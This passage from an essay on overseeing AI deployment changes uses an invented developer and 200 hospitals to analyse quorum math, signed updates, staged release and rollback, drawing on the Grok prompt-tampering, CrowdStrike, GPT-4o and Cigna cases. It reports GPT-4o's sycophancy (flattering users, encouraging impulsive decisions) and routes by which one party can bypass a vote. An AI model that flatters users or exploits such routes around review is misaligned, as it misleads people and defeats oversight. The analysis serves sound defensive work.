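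Some people, including Amodei, who runs an AI company, want an outside body with the power to refuse approval in advance. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block models it finds unacceptable. He bases the proposal on the FAA. The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A draft federal bill that DLA Piper describes would license private verification organisations for audits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement to his principles for legislation.

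The FAA model fits less well than the proposal suggests, because private testing organisations hired by developers and inspected by a government would fall somewhere between Boeing's delegates and the commercial ethics boards. They would need protection from the same pressures, which come from the company that pays them and from competitors willing to be more lenient. The government could remove much of both pressures by assigning testers to developers at random and collecting the fees itself. It would also need enough expert staff of its own to notice when the version in use is no longer the one that was tested.

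## Quorums, vetoes and signing keys

When several people or organisations share the power to approve a change, they need a rule for combining their answers and a way to stop anyone from installing a change the group refused. The rule sets a quorum, the number of approvers who must agree before a change takes effect. If $k$ of a fixed group of $n$ approvers must agree, engineers call it $k$-of-$n$ approval. A majority rule requires more than half the group, such as 3 of 5. A unanimous rule requires everyone, so it gives each member a veto. In general, it takes $n-k+1$ refusals to stop a change.

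### Five reviewers and one bad change

Suppose five reviewers each miss a bad change with probability $m$, and their misses are unrelated. The change takes effect if at least $k$ of them miss it:

$$P(\text{bad change passes}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, m^j (1-m)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $j$ reviewers miss the flaw. With a 30% miss rate and a 3-of-5 rule, the terms are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%. The same formula gives the rest of this table, where each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of good changes:

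| Rule | Bad change passes (30% miss rate) | Bad change passes (86.4% miss rate) | Good change refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% | 86% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 98% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 86% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 48% | 14% |

The 86.4% miss rate, from Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, is only an illustration.

At a 30% miss rate, a 4-of-5 rule stops more bad changes than a single reviewer and refuses fewer good ones. At an 86.4% miss rate, a majority vote is worse than a single reviewer. Condorcet proved in 1785 that majority voting helps when reviewers are usually right and harms when they are usually wrong, because it strengthens whatever they already tend to do.

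Unanimity stops the most bad changes, but it also blocks good ones. The invented hospitals send 30 risky changes a week to full review, and a unanimous panel would refuse three or four of the roughly 25 good ones. Under any of these rules, five two-hour reviews of each change would take 300 hours a week, compared with 60 for one review of each.

People may also check less carefully when they know that four colleagues are checking too. If sharing the job raised each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 45%, a bad change would pass a 3-of-5 vote 41% of the time, and the hospitals would have been better off with one reviewer working alone, who would miss 30%. The vote does worse than that single reviewer once each voter's miss rate exceeds about 39%.

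If each of five reviewers has a 90% chance of being available on a given day, all five are available on only 59% of days, but at least three are available on 99%. A panel that requires unanimous approval will therefore need deputies or a rule for when a reviewer doesn't respond, though a rule that counts silence as approval would let changes pass without everyone's agreement.

### Flaws that nobody on the panel can see

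The 0.24% figure depends on the assumption that reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose instead that 3% of flaws are a shared blind spot, invisible to all five, perhaps because the reviewers all read the same test report. To keep each reviewer's overall miss rate at 30%, the miss rate on the remaining flaws must be

$$m' = \frac{0.30 - 0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.278$$

The chance that a bad change passes a unanimous vote is then

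$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.278^5 \approx 3.2\%$$

This is thirteen times the earlier figure, although each reviewer is exactly as good as before. Nobody could detect the difference by measuring reviewers one at a time. The effect also grows with the size of the panel:

| Reviewers who must all agree | Unrelated misses | 3% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.5% |
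| 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3.0% |

Doubling the panel from five to ten achieves almost nothing. Suppose the hospitals instead replace one of the five with someone who works differently, for example by running the update on a copy of an unusual hospital's settings. This person misses half of all flaws, more than the other reviewers do, but catches half of the flaws that the others can't see. The share of bad changes that pass falls from 3.2% to 1.8%. A panel of this person and only three of the original reviewers would let through 2.5%, which is still better than the original five. Once a panel has a few competent members, adding different evidence and methods helps more than adding votes.

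*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that the approvers of an AI agent's actions should include a checker of written rules, a checker of the system's current state, a simulator and, for serious cases, a person. Each has a different weakness. For example, a rule checker may apply the policy correctly to outdated facts, and a person may understand the purpose of a change but overlook a malformed field. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure how much the approvers' errors overlap.

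Every approver in this design judges the same fixed record, which sets out the proposed change, the relevant conditions, the policies, the risks and the limits on what may happen. This ensures that they all approve the same thing. But they can also all miss the same fact, because the design deliberately excludes anything that an operator merely remembers. If nobody has written down that the clerk who repairs failed bookings is on leave, no approver will consider it. The hospitals could require everyone to approve exactly the same change while encouraging each approver to look for evidence outside the record.

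The smallest useful quorum is two out of two, often called the two-person rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An operator may not act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, and these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. The rule will apply from December 2027.

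The rule covers decisions based on a system's output, not changes to the system, but a hospital could easily adopt it for changes. The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's answer may repeat it. Even people who check separately can make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred photograph with the system's suggested name beside it.

### When someone goes around the review

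Requiring a vote on changes doesn't stop someone who can install a change without one. In May 2025 somebody got around the AI company xAI's review process for changes to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok. According to the company's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the unauthorised change took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. On the social network X, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about something else.

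xAI reversed the change and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to problem answers around the clock. The statement didn't identify the person responsible or explain how they avoided the review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would close the gap.

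A similar change had reached users in February. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's prompt had included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt and xAI removed the line once they complained. Publishing the prompt helped only after the change was in use, and it didn't prevent the change in May. Publishing prompts and monitoring answers help people notice a bad change sooner. Of the promised remedies, only the extra checks before a change takes effect would limit who can make one.

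### Signing the exact version

Each deployment can enforce a vote by refusing any change that lacks enough valid signatures. The Update Framework, a public design begun in 2009 for protecting software updates, describes how to do this using two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and altering one character of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

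If the invented developer and hospitals used the framework with a 3-of-5 rule, a common update would go through these steps:

1. The developer assembles the update and lists the hash and size of every file in it.
2. Each reviewer who approves the update signs that list with their own key.
3. Each hospital's software counts the valid signatures. A key counts once, even if its signature appears several times.
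4. The software rejects a list that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it already trusts.
5. It downloads the files and recalculates their hashes. The assistant gets access to them only if they match the list.

If the developer corrects even a typing error after the vote, the hashes no longer match and the reviewers must sign again. This guards against the kind of version mismatch that misled officials in the 737 MAX case. It would also make published prompts easier to trust. A prompt on GitHub isn't necessarily the one in use, but a server that runs only signed prompts would link the published prompt to the one in use.

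The framework also protects against an attacker who keeps a hospital on an old, faulty version by hiding newer ones. An automated process regularly signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest version. The key for this process has to stay on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal, so the framework doesn't let it approve any files. The reviewers' keys should stay offline.

Signatures protect only what the list includes. If the list covers prompts and tools but omits the assistant's memory, the assistant can still alter its own behaviour by storing notes. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a hospital can't hash the weights itself and has to trust the developer's word. A valid signature proves only that someone used a reviewer's key, not that the reviewer opened the files.

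A reviewer's reasons can also become outdated while the files stay the same. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that approvers sign each change together with a hash of the evidence they relied on. The approval is valid for a limited time, and the organisation can withdraw it. As in Shajari's proposal, a program rejects outdated approvals just before the change takes effect. It also checks that conditions haven't moved too far from the evidence, and only this program has the credentials to alter the live system. If the evidence for the outpatient manager's rule about knee patients had included a list of open clinics, the program would not have installed the rule after the clinic closed.

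He and Yu ran a prototype through 2,500 attempts and describe the measurements as preliminary. They acknowledge that false evidence from a compromised but authorised source could still get through.

Organisations have to choose how long a signature lasts. In Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer’s implementation of The Update Framework*, the default is 52 weeks, though Red Hat recommends a shorter period. A year is a long time for a hospital to keep accepting an update based on an old review, but if approvals lasted a week, reviewers would spend much of their time renewing them. Expiry blocks only new installations, so a version already running continues to run.

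### Lost keys and replacement keys

Developers are more likely to lose their signing keys than to leak them, according to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, although they tend to worry about theft. If each of five reviewers has an independent 5% chance of losing a key in a given year, a unanimous rule has a 23% chance of blocking all updates because at least one key is missing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, updates stop only if at least three keys are lost, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. A rule that is excellent for catching flaws can therefore be poor for managing keys. The real quorum is the number of signatures the software requires, so it is hard to set one rule for review and another for keys.

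The hospitals therefore need a way to replace keys. In The Update Framework, a file called the root lists the valid keys for each task and how many signatures the task requires. The people who sign the root file use a separate set of keys, which they should keep offline. They can replace lost or stolen keys, but this also gives them power over every future vote, because they can choose approvers who will agree with them.

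The framework limits this power by requiring each new root file to have enough signatures under both the old rules and the new ones. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the change needs at least two of the old keys and three of the new. A group therefore can't appoint itself as the new panel without approval from enough of the old signers. A hospital that has been offline for a year must also check every intermediate version in order, so it can't skip a change that the old signers never approved.

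This protection fails if attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold. The specification advises organisations to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and warns that safe recovery is then nearly impossible.

### The smallest group that can force a change

Key replacement is one of several routes around a vote. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, give a method for finding the others. It starts from one specific action, such as installing a particular update, and works as follows:

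1. List every route by which the action could happen, including updates, account recovery, emergency overrides and maintenance access.
2. For each route $w$, write down $\mathrm{Req}(w)$, the set of independent parties whose cooperation it needs. People or machines under common control count as one party.
3. Discard any set that contains a smaller set from the list.

The sets that remain are the smallest groups able to force the action:

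$$\mathcal{M} = \min_{\subseteq}\,\{\mathrm{Req}(w)\}$$

In one example, a device normally signs documents when one party issues a command and another accepts it. A third party maintains the device and can install new firmware that signs documents without either of them. The smallest groups that can get a document signed are therefore the first two parties together, or the maintainer alone. In another example, a company releases a payment when two of three managers approve. If one department can recover all three managers' login details, it can supply both approvals by itself.

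Wu and colleagues also ask whether one party can weaken a check without bypassing it. That party might rewrite the check's rule, switch it off, or supply all of its inputs. For example, if the hospitals gave one of the five votes to a program that approves any update with a passing test report, the developer could control that vote by writing the report.

Wu and colleagues then apply the method to a product of their employer, the Chinese security company Havenlon. Normally, a signature requires five parties: a Linux computer that sends the request, a user, an online service, a chip that checks the user's and the service's signatures, and a chip that signs. But the Linux computer can replace the certificates the checking chip uses to recognise the user and the service. It can then sign for both, so only three parties are needed. They found no separate approval for replacing the certificates.

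The paper exposes a weakness in its authors' own product, which counts in its favour, but the evidence is limited. It is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't inspect the code behind the Havenlon analysis. The analysis also assumes that different parties control the two chips, which the company's documents don't establish. The method finds only the routes that somebody thinks to list. It also doesn't estimate how likely the members of a group are to work together, so three close colleagues may be a weaker safeguard than two people from rival organisations.

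### Who can force an update on the hospitals

Suppose the invented developer and hospitals adopt a 3-of-5 rule for common updates. Two reviewers work for the developer and three for hospitals, so the developer needs at least one hospital reviewer to agree. Three other people hold root keys, two of them at the developer, and any two can replace the reviewers' keys. An inventory of the routes might look like this:

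| Route | Who must cooperate | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | Any three reviewers | 3 |
| Replacing reviewers' keys | Any two root key holders | 2 |
| Recovering "lost" keys | The IT contractor who resets all reviewers' accounts | 1 |
| Changing the rules | The release manager, who can label an update "routine" and skip the vote | 1 |
| Emergency repair | The developer's on-call engineer | 1 |

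The policy requires three people for an update, but any of three individuals can force one alone. The developer can also install an update without any other organisation's agreement, even if every hospital reviewer has refused it, because it employs the release manager, the on-call engineer and two of the root key holders.

To fix this, the hospitals would have to close or narrow the other routes, because adding reviewers to the panel would not help. A replacement key could require signatures from three of the remaining reviewers, the same number as an update. No single organisation should hold enough root keys to act alone. Any change to the definition of "routine" should also need three reviewers' signatures.

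The emergency route is harder to fix. If a security flaw appears at three in the morning, waiting for three reviewers could leave 200 hospitals exposed. The on-call engineer could still act alone, but only to switch off a tool or withdraw a permission, and the change could lapse after 48 hours unless three reviewers sign it. An engineer who switches off the wrong tool could still stop urgent messages from reaching a nurse.

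Each hospital also has its own ways to bypass the quorum. A local administrator who can edit the assistant's prompt on the live server doesn't need anyone's vote. If the server rejects unsigned prompts, the administrator may be able to replace the software that checks signatures. The hospital could give control of that software to someone else. It should also repeat the inventory whenever it changes suppliers or reorganises its staff. If two hospitals merge their IT departments, for example, one administrator may gain control of two reviewers' keys, so fewer people are needed to approve a change even though the voting rule is the same.

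## Releasing an approved change in stages and reversing it

Reviewers approve a common update before any hospital has used it. Statistical tests and trial runs on copied settings can show them how it will probably behave, but an update that is very likely to work at any one of the 200 invented hospitals can still be likely to fail somewhere. This evidence is good enough for trying the update at a few hospitals but not for installing it everywhere. In a staged release, the developer gives the change to a few deployments first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

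The reviewers can write the stages into the approval itself, so that they sign a plan like this one:

1. Choose first hospitals that between them have the main kinds of local settings.
2. Write down the stop conditions, which are the results that will end the trial.
3. Install the update at those hospitals only, and watch for a fixed time.
4. If no stop condition occurs, widen the release to a larger group, watch again, and then release it to everyone.
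5. Keep the old version ready to restore until the new one has run everywhere for some weeks.

Starting with volunteers may hide problems, because hospitals that volunteer probably have capable IT staff and ordinary settings. Suppose an update causes problems only at hospitals that let the assistant book urgent requests into the next free slot, and 20 of the 200 do. Ten hospitals drawn at random would include none of those 20 about a third of the time, and ten volunteers might miss them more often.

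### How much a trial can reveal

Let $q$ be the chance that a flaw shows itself at any one hospital on any one day. If $n$ hospitals try the update for $d$ days, the chance that the flaw shows itself at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{nd}$$

If $q$ is 2%, watching ten hospitals for a week has a 76% chance of revealing the flaw, and watching twenty has a 94% chance. The formula depends only on the product $nd$, so watching ten hospitals for two weeks also gives 94%. In practice, the longer trial is better for finding flaws that take time to appear, and the larger one is better for finding flaws that depend on local settings.

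Releasing an update to all 200 hospitals at once would reveal a flaw faster than releasing it to ten first. If the flaw has a 2% chance of causing an incident at each hospital each day, a full release has a 98% chance of revealing it on the first day. But staging reduces the harm between the first incident and the moment somebody stops the update. If stopping it takes two days, the flaw causes an average of about eight more incidents at 200 hospitals, compared with less than 0.5 at ten.

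The formula assumes that incidents are independent and that staff recognise each one. If they recognise only half, the 76% falls to about 50%. It also assumes that the flaw can appear at every hospital in the trial. If only one of the ten hospitals books urgent requests into the next free slot, the chance of finding a flaw tied to that rule within a week is only 13%. To raise that chance to 94%, the developer would need to include all 20 hospitals with the rule in the first stage, so running the update on copies of their settings beforehand is easier.

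Rare flaws mostly escape:

| Chance of an incident per hospital per day | Revealed by 10 hospitals in a week | Revealed by 50 hospitals in two weeks | Incidents at all 200 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76% | over 99.9% | 4 a day |
| 0.2% | 13% | 75% | 3 a week |
| 0.02% | 1.4% | 13% | 1 every 25 days |

No practical trial would detect a flaw in the bottom row, but such a flaw may matter a great deal if each incident is a lost cancer referral.

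A staged release can also miss flaws that take a long time to show. If an update books six-month check-ups at the wrong clinic, nothing goes visibly wrong for six months, however many hospitals the developer watches. Other flaws appear only once the update reaches all the deployments. A regional patient transport service may cope with ten assistants each requesting rides at eight in the morning but be overloaded by 200. Widening the release in several steps helps, because the service would probably slow down at 50 or 100 hospitals before it failed.

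Trials also overlap. If the developer ships an update every week and each one runs for a week at ten hospitals and then a week at fifty, two trials are always in progress, and staff may not know which update caused a problem. If the same ten hospitals always go first, their patients bear most of the risk. Rotating which hospitals go first would spread that risk and test updates in more settings over the year.

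### Setting the stop conditions

The developer and the hospitals should agree on stop conditions before the trial, because people who have spent months on an update will be good at explaining away a bad result. Some conditions can be absolute, such as stopping if one patient sees another's appointments. Others have to be based on rates, which vary by chance. Suppose ten hospitals each average 50 missed visits a week, for an expected total of 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. If the trial stops at 545 missed visits in a week, it will stop about 2% of harmless updates, and it will catch an update that raises missed visits by 9% only about half the time.

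Adding more measures makes false alarms more common. Twenty unrelated measures, each as strict as this one, would stop about a third of harmless updates. Tracking a few measures that matter to patients is more useful than tracking everything the software can count. The hospitals should also compare the trial group with the other 190 in the same week, so that they don't mistake the effects of a snowstorm for those of a bad update.

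Missing data should count as a stop condition too, since an assistant that has crashed doesn't report any faults. Stopping the release should be easier than widening it, because a mistaken stop usually delays the release by only a few days. Any hospital in the trial, or the monitoring software, could stop the release on its own, while widening it would need a person's sign-off.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

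CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for updates. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could keep any of their computers one or two versions behind. The other channel carried "Rapid Response Content", configuration files that set which behaviour the sensor looks for. These files had no staged release, and customers' version settings didn't apply to them. A customer that kept its computers behind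 the latest sensor version could therefore receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault that later crashed Windows, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In February, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a type of file with 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The tests put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The new type passed a stress test in March, and the first four sets of instructions that used it worked without trouble. In July, one of two new sets required a specific value in the 21st field. An automated validator passed it because the validator was also built for 21 inputs. Sensors then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

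CrowdStrike relied on the March test, the validator and earlier successful releases when it sent out the July file. None of those releases had used the faulty field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. A staged release would very probably have caught the flaw, since crashes are easy to notice and even a small first group would have had many within the hour. CrowdStrike also had little reason to hurry, because the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

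CrowdStrike now tests every field with something other than a wildcard, and its sensor checks how many inputs it has before reading them. The company releases new content to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, waiting at each step, and customers can choose where and when to install it. *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed the extra release stages as complete by 6 August 2024, less than three weeks after the crash, which suggests that staging was already feasible before the crash.

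An AI developer could easily make the mistake of releasing new model weights in stages but sending prompt edits to every deployment at once, because it regards them as "only configuration".

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI first tried an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on a small group, and released it because the trial went well. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

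OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before launching a new version of its model. Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares two versions among a small share of users, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' vague doubt and launched the new version.

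The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users often favour agreeable answers, so the A/B test counted something close to the flaw itself as a success. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. Part of the flaw also took time to appear. In a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

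OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

A week after the failure, OpenAI promised to change its approval rules. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is an expert's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The company's account can't show how well it kept these promises.

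A hospital could stop a release from widening whenever a named tester has an unresolved doubt, until someone has investigated what felt wrong. Testers who doubt everything would slow down every update, so the hospital would need to track whose doubts turn out to be right. It should also be wary of using patient satisfaction as a measure, since patients may well prefer an assistant that grants every request for an early appointment, even when this delays sicker patients.

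### Rules for updating cars

Carmakers also send software to many machines in different configurations, and regulators have written rules for doing so. The original version of UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, requires a manufacturer to have a process for identifying which vehicles an update is for. Before issuing the update, the manufacturer must check it against the last known software and hardware of those vehicles and keep a record of the result. It must also identify any systems that depend on the one it is updating. An authority certifies this whole process for up to three years and can check at any time that the manufacturer still follows it.

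For the invented hospitals, the equivalent would be a current list of every hospital's prompts, tools and permissions, and a rule that the developer can't send an update to a hospital whose configuration it doesn't know. The rule would also usefully require any hospital that wanted updates to report its local changes.

The regulation's recovery rule covers only over-the-air updates that fail or are interrupted. In those cases, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power for the recovery before the update starts. The rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake badly. The GPT-4o update also installed without trouble, so AI deployments need a broader rule that lets the operator return to an earlier version when the new one works as designed but does harm.

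China gives the state a larger part in individual updates. In February 2025 two government bodies, the industry ministry and the market regulator, issued a notice on connected cars. A summary by a law firm, CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, sets out four routes:

| Kind of update | What the carmaker must do first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters alone | File it with the authorities |
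| Changes those parameters | Obtain a permit for the changed product and file the update |
| Concerns autonomous driving | Obtain a permit |
| Repairs a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

The owner must also agree before an update begins. According to CarNewsChina's *China's MIIT tightens regulations on autonomous driving features, banning key functions* (2025), the ministry wants carmakers to issue fewer updates, and emergency updates require recall procedures and the market regulator's approval. In August 2025, the market regulator, SAMR (2025), published a draft that would bar carmakers from releasing insufficiently tested versions or using updates to hide defects.

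Staged release can conflict with rules on product testing because the first group of users is, in effect, testing the product. CarSifu's *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* reports that carmakers may no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars without approval. The objection behind this rule is fair, and it also applies to hospitals, because patients at the first ten to get a change haven't agreed to go first. But if the developer skips the trial at those ten, patients at all 200 hospitals become the test group. The Chinese notice partly addresses this with what it calls sandbox supervision. Once makers of cars with driver assistance have a product permit, they submit a plan for in-depth testing, and the regulator supervises that testing within a controlled group.

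The central approach makes it hard for a company to repair a dangerous fault quietly, and it probably keeps some bad versions off the road. It also slows releases, and the delay matters most when the old version is the dangerous one.

### When waiting also does harm

Suppose attackers discover a security flaw in the appointment assistant and break into 1% of unrepaired hospitals each day. The developer has a fix, but there is a 5% chance that it will disrupt every hospital that installs it. Suppose also that a trial at ten hospitals, however short, would reveal the disruption. The expected number of hospitals harmed depends on how long the other 190 wait:

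| Length of the trial | Broken into while waiting | Disrupted by the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One hour | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One day | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| One week | 12.9 | 0.5 | 13.4 |

The week-long trial does more harm than no trial, and the one-hour trial does far less harm than either. An hour would reveal only faults as obvious as CrowdStrike's, and the table leaves out the wait for a corrected fix if the first one is faulty. Even so, urgency usually justifies shortening the first stage but seldom skipping it.

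A short trial can't settle questions that take longer to answer, so the approval should be temporary. The invented hospitals could let the usual three reviewers approve an urgent fix for two weeks after a quick look. Somebody would review the fix in full, as if it were a new proposal, before the approval expired. The reviewers would also decide in advance what happens if nobody does. Returning to the old version would reopen the security flaw, so the safer default might be to switch off the affected tool, which is inconvenient enough to make someone finish the review. Repeated renewals would make the approval permanent without a full review, so one renewal seems a sensible limit.

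The fix should also change as little as possible. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt was a small stopgap, which the company replaced within days by restoring the whole earlier version. A developer that adds new features to a security repair is asking for quick approval of changes that could wait.

The hospitals should count how often anyone uses the urgent route. CrowdStrike built its fast channel to respond quickly to new threats, but the file that caused the crash came through it in regular operations. If a third of the invented developer's updates were labelled urgent, the quick look would have become a routine form of review.

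### Hospitals that stay on the old version

Operators who have the right to refuse an update will sometimes do so, and the developer then has to maintain more than one version. CrowdStrike had to add its repair to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onwards because customers were running different ones. Each supported version needs its own copy of every security fix, tested separately. A hospital running a version that nobody supports will eventually stop getting fixes.

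If hospitals must install ten updates in sequence, there are at most eleven possible versions, compared with 1,024 if they can pick freely. CrowdStrike's rule for its sensor limited the choice to the latest version and the two before it. Under a rule like that, a hospital can delay an update but can't refuse it permanently. The outpatient manager who objects to automatic cancellations would have to accept them two releases later or find another supplier.

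A developer can reduce this problem by separating fixes from changes in behaviour. If the new cancellation rule comes as a setting that each hospital can leave off, the manager can refuse it and still receive every security fix. More settings mean more combinations to test, so the developer might reserve such settings for changes that affect patients' care.

Hospitals that delay or refuse an update also help the others by giving the developer a comparison group for flaws that appear too slowly for a week's trial to reveal. They may also avoid a bad update altogether, as computers with a sensor older than version 7.11 did on 19 July. But hospitals that refuse updates probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the developer could make a fairer comparison by asking a few randomly chosen hospitals to wait three months. That delay would be reasonable for a new booking feature but wrong for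 a security fix.

### What a rollback can't restore

A rollback is a change to a working system, and it can fail. The new version may have stored notes in a format that the old one can't read, so the developer should test the rollback on a copy of the system before the first hospital installs the update. CrowdStrike included rollback tests in its list of improvements after the crash.

Signing rules can also block a reversal. The Update Framework rejects lower version numbers to stop attackers from reinstalling old flaws, but this also prevents a legitimate return to the old version. The reviewers in the hypothetical example could sign two lists at once, one for the update, numbered 42, and one for the old files, numbered 43. The hospitals could then restore the old version at night without waking three reviewers. Someone would have to guard the second list, since anyone who holds it could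 force the hospitals back to the old version.

Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that had crashed stayed down until somebody repaired them. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of sensors were back online by 24 July, five days after the withdrawal, and about 99% by 29 July. OpenAI could replace its model in a day, but doing so didn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

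At the hospitals, the slot from a cancelled visit may have gone to another patient, and a patient sent to the wrong building may have given up and gone home. Staff can repair some of this if the assistant records every action and which version took it. At 500 messages a week per hospital, a week's trial at ten hospitals leaves 5,000 messages to check, or about 83 hours of work at a minute each. A week at all 200 hospitals leaves 100,000 messages, or nearly 1,700 hours of work, and some patients would wait all that time for a correction.

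During the trial, the hospitals would do better not to let the assistant take irreversible actions on its own. It could propose cancellations, and a clerk could confirm each one. But this wouldn't test how the assistant behaves without a clerk, so removing the clerk should be a separate stage that again starts at only a few hospitals.

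## Checking that a sign-off is still a review

Quorums, staged releases and temporary approvals all depend on somebody's signature, but a signature doesn't show whether the signer read anything. Two American cases, one still in court, show what can happen when nobody checks that signers review what they approve.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurer's refusal to pay on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check whether the diagnosis code on a claim is on a list of those that justify the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor.

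In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

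The published account began with Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a physician. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, and he found the denial letter suspiciously vague. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

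Cigna called the report riddled with errors. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors review the rest. Patients have already had the treatment by then, and their physicians can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that each mismatch gets individual review, with no more than 50 going to a doctor at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. But no doctor sees the claims that make up the 94%. A more useful figure would be how often doctors looked at a mismatch and decided to pay, which Cigna's statement doesn't give.

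According to HealthLeaders, two congressional investigations followed, one into Cigna and one into the use of algorithms to deny claims in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people. Patients sued in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. On that assumption, he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also found that three of the six patients' claims hadn't gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces its own letter, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

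Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that all six patients had failed to state a proper claim for the benefits themselves, though they could try again. The judge let other claims proceed about unfair competition and Cigna's duties to its members. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking testimony, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). No court had yet decided whether the doctors' sign-off counted as a review.

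### Robo-signing

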